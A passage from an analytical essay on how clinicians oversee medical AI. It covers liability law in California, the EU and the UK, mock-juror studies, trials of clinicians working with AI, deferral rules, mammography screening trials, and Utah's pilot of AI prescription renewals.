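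The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) notes that physicians must still meet the standard of care, meaning the skill and care of reasonably careful physicians in similar circumstances. To prescribe a drug, they need an appropriate prior examination and a medical reason. They don't have to see the patient in person or talk to them in real time if remote care meets the standard. A doctor who approves 60 doses without reading them could therefore violate these requirements even if the clinic complied with AB 1979.

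Enforcement is similarly lopsided, with doctors more exposed under AB 1979 than the hospitals that set their schedules. The law places its main duty on facilities, clinics and medical offices, but it names a disciplinary body only for violations by physicians. Licensing boards can also seek an injunction if a violation amounts to practising without a licence. In July, lawmakers removed a clause that made every violation an act of unfair competition. The law preserves remedies under other laws, so an agency may still be able to act against a hospital.

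The law also doesn't apply to automated documentation that involves no professional judgement, such as reminders. It isn't clear whether this exemption covers AI scribes, because they select which of the patient's remarks go in the record.

### The UK's recommendations

The UK has no equivalent of Article 14 or AB 1979. In October 2026 it accepted 44 recommendations from its National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, including some on oversight and on patients' right to know. These recommendations don't bind hospitals until ministers or regulators turn them into rules, and their effect will depend on whether the rules require hospitals to measure their oversight or only to describe it.

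Court decisions govern much of this area. Under the test from *Bolam* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would support what they did. *Bolitho* later added that this opinion must withstand logical analysis. Since *Montgomery* (2015), doctors must also tell patients about material risks and reasonable alternatives. A patient who was not told that the software and the doctor disagreed might argue that the disagreement was material.

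### The thyroid nodule

Negligence law applies only after someone has been hurt, when everyone knows which answer was right. Toro-Tobon and colleagues describe an endocrinologist who disagrees with the AI about whether a thyroid nodule looks like cancer and has to decide without knowing which answer is right.

| | The nodule is harmless | The nodule is cancer |
|---|---|---|
| She follows the AI | The patient has an unnecessary biopsy and perhaps further treatment. The doctor acted against her own judgement. | The cancer is found in time. |
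| She overrides the AI | The patient avoids a biopsy. The doctor has had to document and justify her decision. | Diagnosis is delayed. The record contains a correct warning that she rejected. |

A doctor can be wrong to follow an AI's cancer warning or to dismiss it, but dismissing it carries more legal risk. Few patients sue over a biopsy that finds no cancer, while many more would sue if their doctor had dismissed a warning about a cancer they had.

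Suppose four of every 100 nodules like this one are cancerous. If the endocrinologist always follows the AI, 96 patients have an unnecessary biopsy. If she always overrides it, four patients get a late diagnosis. Following the AI is better only if a late diagnosis is more than 24 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy (96 divided by 4).

If patients on average consider a late diagnosis 15 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, the doctor should override the AI. But suppose she expects a late diagnosis to cause her 100 times as much trouble as an unnecessary biopsy, because of the lawsuit. Following the AI is then safer for her, and 96 patients have a needle in the neck mainly for her protection. This is called defensive medicine. It long predates AI, but the software adds a written warning to the patient's file, which makes overriding it legally riskier for her.

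The figure of 15 is an average, and the choice depends on what the patient cares about. Someone whose sister died of cancer might consider a late diagnosis 50 times as bad and reasonably want the biopsy. The endocrinologist could tell the patient that she and the software disagree, explain how often each is wrong, and offer a repeat scan in a few months as a third option. A record of this conversation would probably also help the endocrinologist in court. But the conversation takes time, and it doesn't help if neither she nor the hospital knows how often the software raises false alarms.

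The FDA, the EU and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI output. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue more broadly that this shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, who are already short of time and attention, and that such review can't serve as a failsafe for patients. The thyroid case shows that the doctor carries the risk, but it gives weaker support to the claim about the failsafe, because her check might well be right and fear of liability might be what stops her from acting on it.

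### Liability sinks and moral crumple zones

*Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton and colleagues, 2024), published before the group's simulations, explains how doctors come to carry this risk. Clinicians who only accept or reject the software's recommendations can become a mere "sense check" on advice whose origins they don't understand and can't control, yet they remain legally accountable for the decision.

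Patients generally find it easier to sue clinicians than AI developers. To win a negligence claim against a clinician, a patient has to show that the care fell below the accepted standard and caused the harm. To win a claim against the developer, the patient may have to prove a defect inside a complex model. In the UK, it is also uncertain whether software by itself counts as a product under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. A developer can also defend itself by pointing to instructions that tell clinicians to verify every output.

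Calling doctors a liability "sink" is only partly accurate, because they seldom pay damages themselves. Their hospital, a state scheme or an insurer usually does. In England, much of the money would come from the National Health Service, and so from the public. But the doctor may still face months of investigation, a disciplinary hearing and lasting distress. Lawton and colleagues also worry about doctors becoming "second victims", who suffer psychologically after harming a patient.

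The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a similar pattern outside medicine in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a human operator with little control over a highly automated system can, by accident or by design, end up absorbing the blame for its failures, which protects the technology's reputation.

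One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control while flying by hand. Much of the discussion afterwards focused on the pilots' mistakes, but Elish drew attention to the automation, which had left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions and then returned control to them when the speed sensors failed.

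A liability sink concerns legal responsibility, while a moral crumple zone also covers blame from the press, colleagues and the public. A doctor cleared by a court might still lose her patients' trust. Neither idea implies that the human is always blameless. If a doctor has six minutes, good information and a working reject button but doesn't look at the scan, it is not unfair to hold her responsible.

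### What mock jurors decide

*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein et al., 2025) tested how a disagreement with AI affects potential jurors. In the study, 1,334 US adults read about a patient suing a radiologist for missing either a brain bleed or lung cancer. Each participant read one of five randomly assigned versions of the story and then judged whether the radiologist had met the duty of care.

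| What participants read about the AI | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| There was no AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI also missed the problem | 50% | 64% |
| The AI also missed it, and only 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34% | 56% |
| The AI found the problem | 73% | 79% |
| The AI found it, but half of its alarms are false | 49% | 73% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. When the AI had caught what the radiologist missed, the share of participants who sided with the patient was higher than when there was no AI, by about 17 percentage points in the brain bleed case and about 14 in the lung cancer case. When the AI had missed it too, the radiologist gained little or no protection. In these stories, using AI could hurt the radiologist's defence much more than it could help.

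In the brain bleed case, participants were far less likely to blame the radiologist for dismissing an alarm when they were told that half of the AI's alarms were false. In the lung cancer case, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance. A hospital that measures how many of its software's alarms are false may therefore give its doctors a better defence as well as better information.

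Unlike the participants in this experiment, real jurors hear expert witnesses from both sides, receive instructions from a judge and deliberate together. The participants also considered only cases in which the radiologist had missed something, and none in which the radiologist had followed a false alarm and caused an unnecessary operation, so the experiment tests only half of the thyroid dilemma. But if doctors expect juries to behave this way, many will follow the AI whenever it flags something, even when their own judgement is better.

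### Moving liability to developers and hospitals

California nearly changed these incentives with AB 2575, a bill the nurses' union also sponsored. According to an analysis published by the California Legislature, the bill would have prohibited employers from retaliating against a worker solely for overriding decision-support software or for relying on it. It would also have barred anyone who developed, modified, selected or deployed the software from arguing in court that a clinician's failure to override it was a superseding cause.

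A superseding cause is a later event that breaks the causal chain between someone's fault and the harm. Suppose software recommends ten times the right dose of a drug, a doctor approves it and the patient is injured. The developer might argue that it owes nothing because the doctor's failure to stop the order was the real cause. Under AB 2575, the developer couldn't have escaped liability this way. The patient would still have had to prove a case against the developer, and the doctor could still have been liable as well.

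National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills* presented the bills as a way to hold corporations accountable. Newsom vetoed AB 2575 on the day he signed AB 1979. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) reports that he commended AB 2575's goals and urged legislators to return to them. According to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), professional judgement stays with clinicians, but the protections for those who disagree with an algorithm did not become law.

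Patients in California may still be able to defeat the superseding-cause defence, because courts usually hold that a later mistake doesn't break the chain of causation if it was foreseeable. Given the experiments with planted errors and the FDA guidance describing the problem, a developer would find it hard to claim that nobody could have foreseen a doctor following wrong advice.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can presume the defect or the causal link in some cases where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. This should make developers easier to sue, although a wrong output doesn't by itself prove a defect,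 since even good software makes some errors.

Lawton and colleagues focus their proposals for UK law on developers, while Abulibdeh and colleagues would also include the organisations that deploy the tools. The blood pressure clinic shows why deployers should be included. If a doctor gives 60 approvals in ten minutes and a patient is injured as a result, the person who designed the schedule had more control over the outcome than the doctor did.

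### The case for keeping some liability with clinicians

Clinicians know things that developers and hospital managers don't. An endocrinologist, for example, has examined the patient and can ask what matters to her. Liability keeps doctors attentive and can also lead them to refuse tools they have good reason to distrust, which puts pressure on hospitals to buy better ones.

Patients also benefit from having a known defendant. Suing the doctor or hospital that treated them is simpler than suing a foreign developer that may have updated its model since the injury or gone out of business. And developers who carried all the liability might protect themselves by making their software flag anything suspicious. Doctors would then see more false alarms and probably pay less attention to the real ones.

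AB 2575 partly reflected these concerns. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) recorded an amendment that would preserve workers' duties to meet the standard of care and exercise independent judgement. A nurse who carelessly overrode a correct warning could still have faced discipline for poor care.

These arguments justify holding clinicians liable for what they could reasonably have done, but they are much less persuasive when the conditions for substantive oversight were missing. A court could divide the damages according to each party's control over the error. For example, if the software misread a clear scan and the hospital gave the doctor 30 seconds to review it, the developer and the hospital would pay most of the damages. If the doctor had ten minutes and never opened the scan, her share should be much larger.

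Dividing liability this way is fairer but makes cases slower and more expensive, because the court has to establish what the doctor saw, how long she had and how the software usually performs. Hospitals that record these facts to measure their oversight would already have most of the evidence. But some hospitals might hesitate to keep such records, since a log of ten-second approvals could be used against them.

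## Reviewing every case, some cases or none

Most rules on oversight and liability assume that a clinician reviews each AI output. A hospital could instead have clinicians review only some outputs, or let software do certain tasks alone. Many people take for granted that a clinician working with AI does better than either would alone. Whether either alternative is wise depends partly on whether that is true.

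### Are two better than one?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from medicine and other fields, published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but they did 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at a task, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better.

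One likely reason is that people who are good at a task are also good at noticing when the AI is wrong. The losses were mainly in tasks where people chose between options, as doctors often do in diagnosis. Tasks such as writing showed a small gain, but few experiments covered them and the gain could have been due to chance.

Everett and colleagues compared their trial with an earlier one, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), which found something similar. Fifty physicians diagnosed written cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with it and 74% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Part of that gap may be due to skill with the tool, because the researchers wrote careful prompts for GPT-4 while the physicians wrote their own.

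In later trials, AI helped physicians more, but physicians using it did no better than the AI alone. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), Goh and colleagues gave 92 physicians cases in which they had to decide what to do next, such as whether to stop a drug. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it, and about the same as GPT-4 alone. The tool-to-teammate trial had the same pattern. On written cases, physicians who use AI well seem to match it but not outperform it.

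These cases came with the relevant facts already collected. Microsoft's *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) made the task more realistic by revealing findings only when the physician or AI asked a question or ordered a test. Its AI system correctly diagnosed up to 85.5% of a set of very difficult published cases, while 21 experienced physicians averaged 20%. The physicians couldn't search the internet or ask a colleague, so the gap is larger than it would be in a hospital. But developers have since replaced the models in all of these studies with stronger ones, so AI has probably improved further relative to physicians on written cases.

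AI performs much worse when it depends on an untrained person for information. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean and colleagues, 2026), members of the public discussed medical scenarios with a language model. Given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a group without them. Some people left out important details, and others didn't act on good suggestions.

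The best evidence that people still add something to diagnosis comes from pooling independent opinions. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (2025), Zöller, Berger and colleagues combined diagnoses that physicians and language models had made separately for 2,133 cases. Mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only physicians or only models, because the two tended to make different mistakes. A formula combined the diagnoses, so no physician could abandon a correct one after seeing a model's answer.

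Together, these studies favour AI for diagnosis from a complete record. They favour combining AI and clinicians when the two make different errors and the choice between their answers is not left to a hurried doctor. Clinicians have the clearest advantage in examining patients, noticing what nobody has recorded and finding out what the patient wants. This last conclusion rests less on trial results than on the absence of these tasks from most trials.

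### How deferral works

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which radiologists reading chest X-rays did no better on average when they saw an AI's predictions, although the AI was more accurate than almost two-thirds of them. The researchers calculated that a hospital would usually do best to give a case to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and seldom to a radiologist assisted by AI.

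Deferral is a rule for doing this, by which an AI system passes a case to a human instead of deciding it. A hospital could set one up as follows:

1. The AI gives each case a score, such as its estimate of the chance of disease.
2. Using past cases where the right answer is known, the hospital estimates how often the AI and its clinicians are wrong at each level of the score.
3. The hospital decides how bad an error is compared with the cost of a review.
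4. A new case goes to a clinician only if the expected reduction in errors is worth the cost.

If *L* is the cost of an error, *c* is the cost of a review, and *p* is the probability of an error at a given score, the rule is to send the case to a clinician when

*L* × (*p* for the AI − *p* for the clinician) > *c*

Suppose a hospital is willing to review up to 100 scans to prevent one error. Reviewing a scan is then worthwhile only if it reduces the probability of an error by more than one percentage point.

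| AI's score | Scans | AI wrong | Clinician wrong | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 700 | 0.5% | 2% | AI |
| Middle | 200 | 20% | 12% | Clinician |
| High | 100 | 4% | 3.5% | AI |

The AI alone would make 47.5 errors on average and the clinicians alone 41.5. Deferral reduces the average to 31.5, and clinicians read only 200 scans. In the low group, their review would add errors, as in the earlier model of when review does harm. In the high group, clinicians are slightly more accurate than the AI, but they would have to review 200 scans to prevent one error.

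CoDoC, an algorithm that Google researchers published in 2023, learns such thresholds from data. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues describe it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians*. For each past case it needs only the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and the true result, so a hospital can add it to a commercial product without access to the product's underlying model. On stored UK mammograms, CoDoC reduced false alarms by 25% compared with the usual two readers, without missing more cancers, and cut clinicians' workload by 66%. For tuberculosis, it helped with three of the five AI products tested.

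This was a calculation on old records, and real clinicians might behave differently. If only the hard scans reach them, they may become slower, more tired or more suspicious than when they read everything. A deferral rule also can't help with cases where the AI is confidently wrong, because those look like easy ones. In the table, the low group still contains 3.5 errors that nobody looks for.

Someone also has to choose *L*, which is a value judgement of the kind McDougall objected to in Watson. Few patients would know that someone had made it for them.

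### One radiologist or two

MASAI, the Swedish mammography trial mentioned earlier, tested a cautious version of this idea and used AI scores to determine how many radiologists would read each mammogram. Two radiologists normally read each one. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and the software's marks on suspicious areas.

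Hernström and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Digital Health*, compared cancer screening with and without AI in two groups of about 53,000 women each. Radiologists found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it. Using AI reduced the number of readings they made by 44%, from 109,692 to 61,248. False alarms rose only slightly, from 1.4% to 1.5% of women.

Some cancers found at screening grow so slowly that they would never have caused trouble, so finding more isn't necessarily a benefit. Gommers and colleagues therefore counted interval cancers, which appear between a clear result and the next screening, and published the results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial showed that AI support wasn't appreciably worse, which is what it was designed to test. Sensitivity, the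 share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that screening found, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%.

Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the extra cancers would presumably have gone undetected until the next screening or later. Finding them early may save lives, but it will take longer to find out how many.

MASAI is strong evidence that a hospital using AI can safely drop the second reader for most women. A radiologist still read every mammogram in the trial, so it doesn't show that the hospital can drop the first reader too.

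A German study gives some idea of what the remaining reader contributes. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women, about 261,000 of whom had AI-supported screening. The software labelled more than half of the mammograms as normal. It also showed a warning when a radiologist had called a mammogram normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, and these warnings led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Radiologists sent some women for further assessment despite a "normal" label, which led to 20 cancer diagnoses.

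So for every cancer the radiologists caught that the software had missed, the software caught about ten that they had missed. The comparison isn't quite fair to the radiologists, who knew which scans the software had labelled "normal" and may have looked at them less carefully. The 20 cancers the software missed are also a serious matter for the women concerned. A health service that stopped reading the scans labelled "normal" would have to show that its radiologists could prevent more harm by spending the time on other work.

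### Reviewing a consultation afterwards

A clinician can also review a case without being there when the patient describes it. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's test of this approach with g-AMIE, a language-model system that interviews patients by text. The system asks about symptoms but is not allowed to give the patient individual medical advice. It writes up the case with a proposed diagnosis, a plan and a draft message to the patient. A primary care physician later edits these and decides whether to send the message.

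Actors played patients in 60 scenarios. For comparison, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and primary care physicians conducted the same interviews under the same ban on advice, and their work was also reviewed later. Assessors who didn't know who had done each interview rated g-AMIE's interviews, summaries and proposals higher than the clinicians'. The final decisions after review of g-AMIE's work were also better. Reviewing took about 40% less time than physicians had needed to conduct entire consultations by text in earlier research.

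The comparison favours the AI, since clinicians don't normally interview patients by text and aren't used to withholding advice. More importantly for oversight, the researchers didn't plant errors, so the better final decisions may have come from better drafts rather than the physicians' review. The arrangement is close to Model 5 in the Shared CAIRE project, where every clinician insisted on seeing the patient before signing off. But g-AMIE's patients haven't yet heard a recommendation, so a physician who disagrees doesn't have to talk anyone out of a plan.

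### Utah's prescription renewals

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot meant to lead to AI renewing prescriptions without a doctor reviewing each one. The company Doctronic charges $4 to renew a prescription for any of about 190 drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* lists pain management drugs, ADHD drugs and injections among the exclusions. The AI can't start a new drug or change a dose.

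Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, patients seeking a prescription renewal prove their identity and photograph their pill bottle or its label. The system looks up the prescription in a national database and asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent illness. It then approves the renewal or passes the request to a doctor. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor.

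The agreement reduces review in three phases. Doctors check renewals for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives them, and renewals for the next 1,000 patients after it does. From then on, they check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a weaker second phase, in which the company would check only 10% of cases.

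Many reports, including Becker's, describe the first threshold as 250 renewals in each class of drug, but the agreement counts 250 patients overall. If doctors found no dangerous renewals among 250, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.2%. The agreement's drug list has at least nine classes, so an even split over nine would give about 28 patients per class. If doctors found no dangerous renewals among those 28, the rate in that class could still be as high as 10%. One of the classes is blood thinners, which can cause fatal bleeding.

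The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it had started. In a letter dated 20 April and signed by 11 of its 14 members, the board called for the pilot to be suspended immediately. It argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, and that patients who keep refilling without reassessment may stay on outdated treatment for years.

The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) said the pilot was safe because a doctor approved every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. That was a fair reply about the first phase, but it did not defend the later phases, which also worried the board.

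Doctors still seem to be approving every renewal. According to an Associated Press report carried by KSL in July, they were reviewing all orders, and the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. In October, Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported that a doctor still had to approve each one. The agreement's initial 12 months ended that month, and it could be extended once, by up to a year. In November, Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) still described the service as open.

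### What the Utah figures show

Fierce Healthcare reported that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of these recommendations. When the doctor wanted more information instead, a second doctor looked at the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate.

The 97% figure that Doctronic publicizes is a lenient measure. Only disagreements got a second opinion, which could raise the figure but not lower it. The doctors also knew what the AI had recommended, which may have made them more likely to agree. The lack of reported adverse events is also weak evidence about the AI, because doctors were there to stop bad renewals.

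Among the cases that the AI declined to renew, doctors considered 31% of its clinical escalations overly cautious. The company's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. Doing so would move the deferral threshold, which would eliminate some unnecessary reviews but might also let through some of the 69% of escalations that doctors agreed with.

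Nonalgorithmic reports, based on data that journalists obtained, that the service had received 2,317 requests by the end of September and the AI had completed fewer than 600. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the results for the state. In 13 renewals, both reviewing doctors disagreed with the AI and there were safety concerns. If the doctors reviewed no more than 600 renewals, that is at least 2%. This roughly matches the company's own 97% figure, though the result looks less impressive when stated as a rate of disagreement.

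A few months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that the office had no robust evidence that the service helps patients, because it had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases.

### The case for taking clinicians out of the loop

Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, thinks policymakers should stop treating the doctor in the room as the final safeguard, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*. The argument rests partly on the evidence, discussed earlier, that clinicians are poorly prepared to check AI. Hospitals could test the software themselves, but small and poorly funded ones can't afford to, so their clinicians, who are the most rushed, have to do it.

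For now, Price wants regulators and hospitals to give clinicians limited, clearly defined roles, with training and support. For example, a hospital could ask a doctor to confirm that the patient's drug list is right and that the patient belongs to a group on which the developer tested the tool. A doctor can do both in a couple of minutes, which is too little time for anyone to make sure the AI is correct.

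In the longer term, Price wants the FDA to evaluate some AI systems as tools that work with little or no clinician supervision. A developer would have to show that the software is safe when nobody corrects it, and experts would then audit random samples. Such tools could bring expertise to places with few doctors, where requiring review may mean patients get no care. In its proposal to Utah, Doctronic made the same point about rural patients, noting that all but five of the state's counties are short of primary care physicians.

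Price is right that testing the software alone is more honest than testing it with an attentive expert and then selling it to a clinic that has none. But an audit serves a different purpose from a review. Sampling can show that a system has become unsafe, but it protects few of the patients whose cases it covers. Suppose one renewal in 200 is dangerous and the service handles 1,000 a month. About five renewals a month are then dangerous, and a 10% sample will include one every two months on average, by which time the patient may have taken the pills.

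### Who answers for a mistake

When a doctor renews the wrong drug, the patient can complain about a named person with a licence and an insurer. Nonalgorithmic relays an argument from *JAMA Internal Medicine* that automated renewal spreads responsibility among the developer, a doctor who reviewed earlier cases, the state, the pharmacy and the patient who accepted the terms of service. Those terms cap damages and require individual arbitration. The agreement also frees the company from the usual duty to keep medical records and give patients access to them.

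Each renewal still has a named prescriber, but Utah has agreed not to discipline prescribers merely for relying on the AI in this role. That avoids making them liability sinks, but the prescription still carries the name of someone who made no decision about it.

These objections concern the terms on which Utah let the company operate, and the state could change those terms without bringing back a doctor for each case. The company has malpractice insurance, and the agreement preserves patients' legal remedies. A stricter agreement could forbid the cap on damages and require full records. Accountability is therefore a good reason to put conditions on autonomous AI, but a weaker reason to have a doctor sign renewals she hasn't examined.

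### Unusual patients and changed minds

Alan Smith, who chairs the licensing board but was speaking for himself, told the Associated Press that patients' conditions have often changed when he sees them after six months. A patient on a blood thinner may have developed a stomach ulcer, and she may not mention the pain if she doesn't connect it with the drug. Some drugs on the list also need regular blood tests. The agreement has the AI ask whether patients have had these tests, but the researchers in *JAMA Internal Medicine* found nothing in public documents to show that it can see the results. If it can't, its rules for escalating cases can't take those results into account.

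How serious this is depends on what the AI replaces. The board compares the AI with a doctor who reassesses the patient at each refill. According to Doctronic's proposal, clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If most renewals work that way, an AI that asks eight sets of questions may detect more ulcers than the present system does. Utah's pilot has no comparison group, but a trial could test this by randomly assigning patients to the AI or to their usual clinic and comparing bleeding, hospital admissions and missed doses.

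A renewal can also involve the patient's values. Someone who accepted a drug's side effects at 60 might not at 85, when living longer matters less to her than feeling well. The AI's questions listed in the agreement cover whether the drug works and whether it causes harm, but not whether she still wants its benefits. The American College of Physicians (2026) urged the licensing board to press for strong safeguards that preserve physicians' oversight. For this patient, oversight would help only if the physician talked to her, because a physician who approves the renewal from a screen has no more information about her wishes than the software has.

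Price's proposal is therefore most convincing for tasks with a right answer that someone can check later, such as judging whether a scan shows a bleed. It doesn't apply to preference-sensitive decisions.

### Authority that depends on evidence

Two frameworks published in October 2026 propose how an AI could gain more independence. The American Medical Association (AMA) released its framework for agentic AI on 13 October. According to Kallur's summary for the National Law Review, the principle is that clinical authority "should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". Health care providers should ask what clinical function the AI performs, what evidence shows that it can do this and what happens if it fails, what it may do and under what oversight, and who is responsible. The framework isn't binding.

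Abu Dhabi's health regulator published its AI Clinician Framework nine days later. Global Times' *The Department of Health* (2026) describes it as a basis for eventually authorizing AI to do work that now requires a licensed clinician. The regulator would judge an AI system's competence separately for each clinical activity and require stronger evidence for a wider scope.

The AMA and Abu Dhabi both reject a single yes or no to "autonomous AI". This is sensible, since a system that renews blood pressure prescriptions safely may be unable to adjust insulin safely. The AMA's framework allows oversight to change as evidence accumulates and would assign accountability according to each party's control, knowledge and ability to prevent harm, whereas Abu Dhabi requires physician oversight and accountability at every level of scope. Unless Abu Dhabi's later rules give those physicians time and power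 to intervene, they could be held liable for harm they could not prevent.

Support for gradual autonomy within the AMA may also be limited. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, said AI tools that practise medicine on their own should meet very high standards, and that he doesn't think they can.

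Neither framework specifies how much evidence is enough. Abu Dhabi has left its thresholds to later standards, but Utah's newer pilots are more specific. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that Nolla Health's app, which prescribes acne creams and gels, must agree with reviewing physicians in at least 95% of cases and miss no case requiring immediate referral before its review is reduced. HealthDay reports that physicians will check prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance and the next 400 afterwards, then at least 10% each month. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that August AI, a second renewal service, will have outside evaluators, better access to health records and a formula for judging which drugs are too risky.

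These are improvements on the Doctronic agreement, which named benchmarks without setting pass marks. But 95% agreement with doctors is a strange target for software that may be better than they are in some cases and dangerously wrong in others. A harmless disagreement over two creams counts as much as a serious mistake, though the separate rule on referrals partly corrects for this. Few of the first 100 patients are likely to need referral, so a perfect record on that rule won't prove much.

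If an AI's authority depends on its continued good performance, someone must be able to withdraw that authority. After five years of letting software renew prescriptions, a clinic may have no doctors with time to review renewals again, and its doctors may be out of practice. It would need to decide in advance which audit results would require doctors to resume reviewing, and keep enough of them available.
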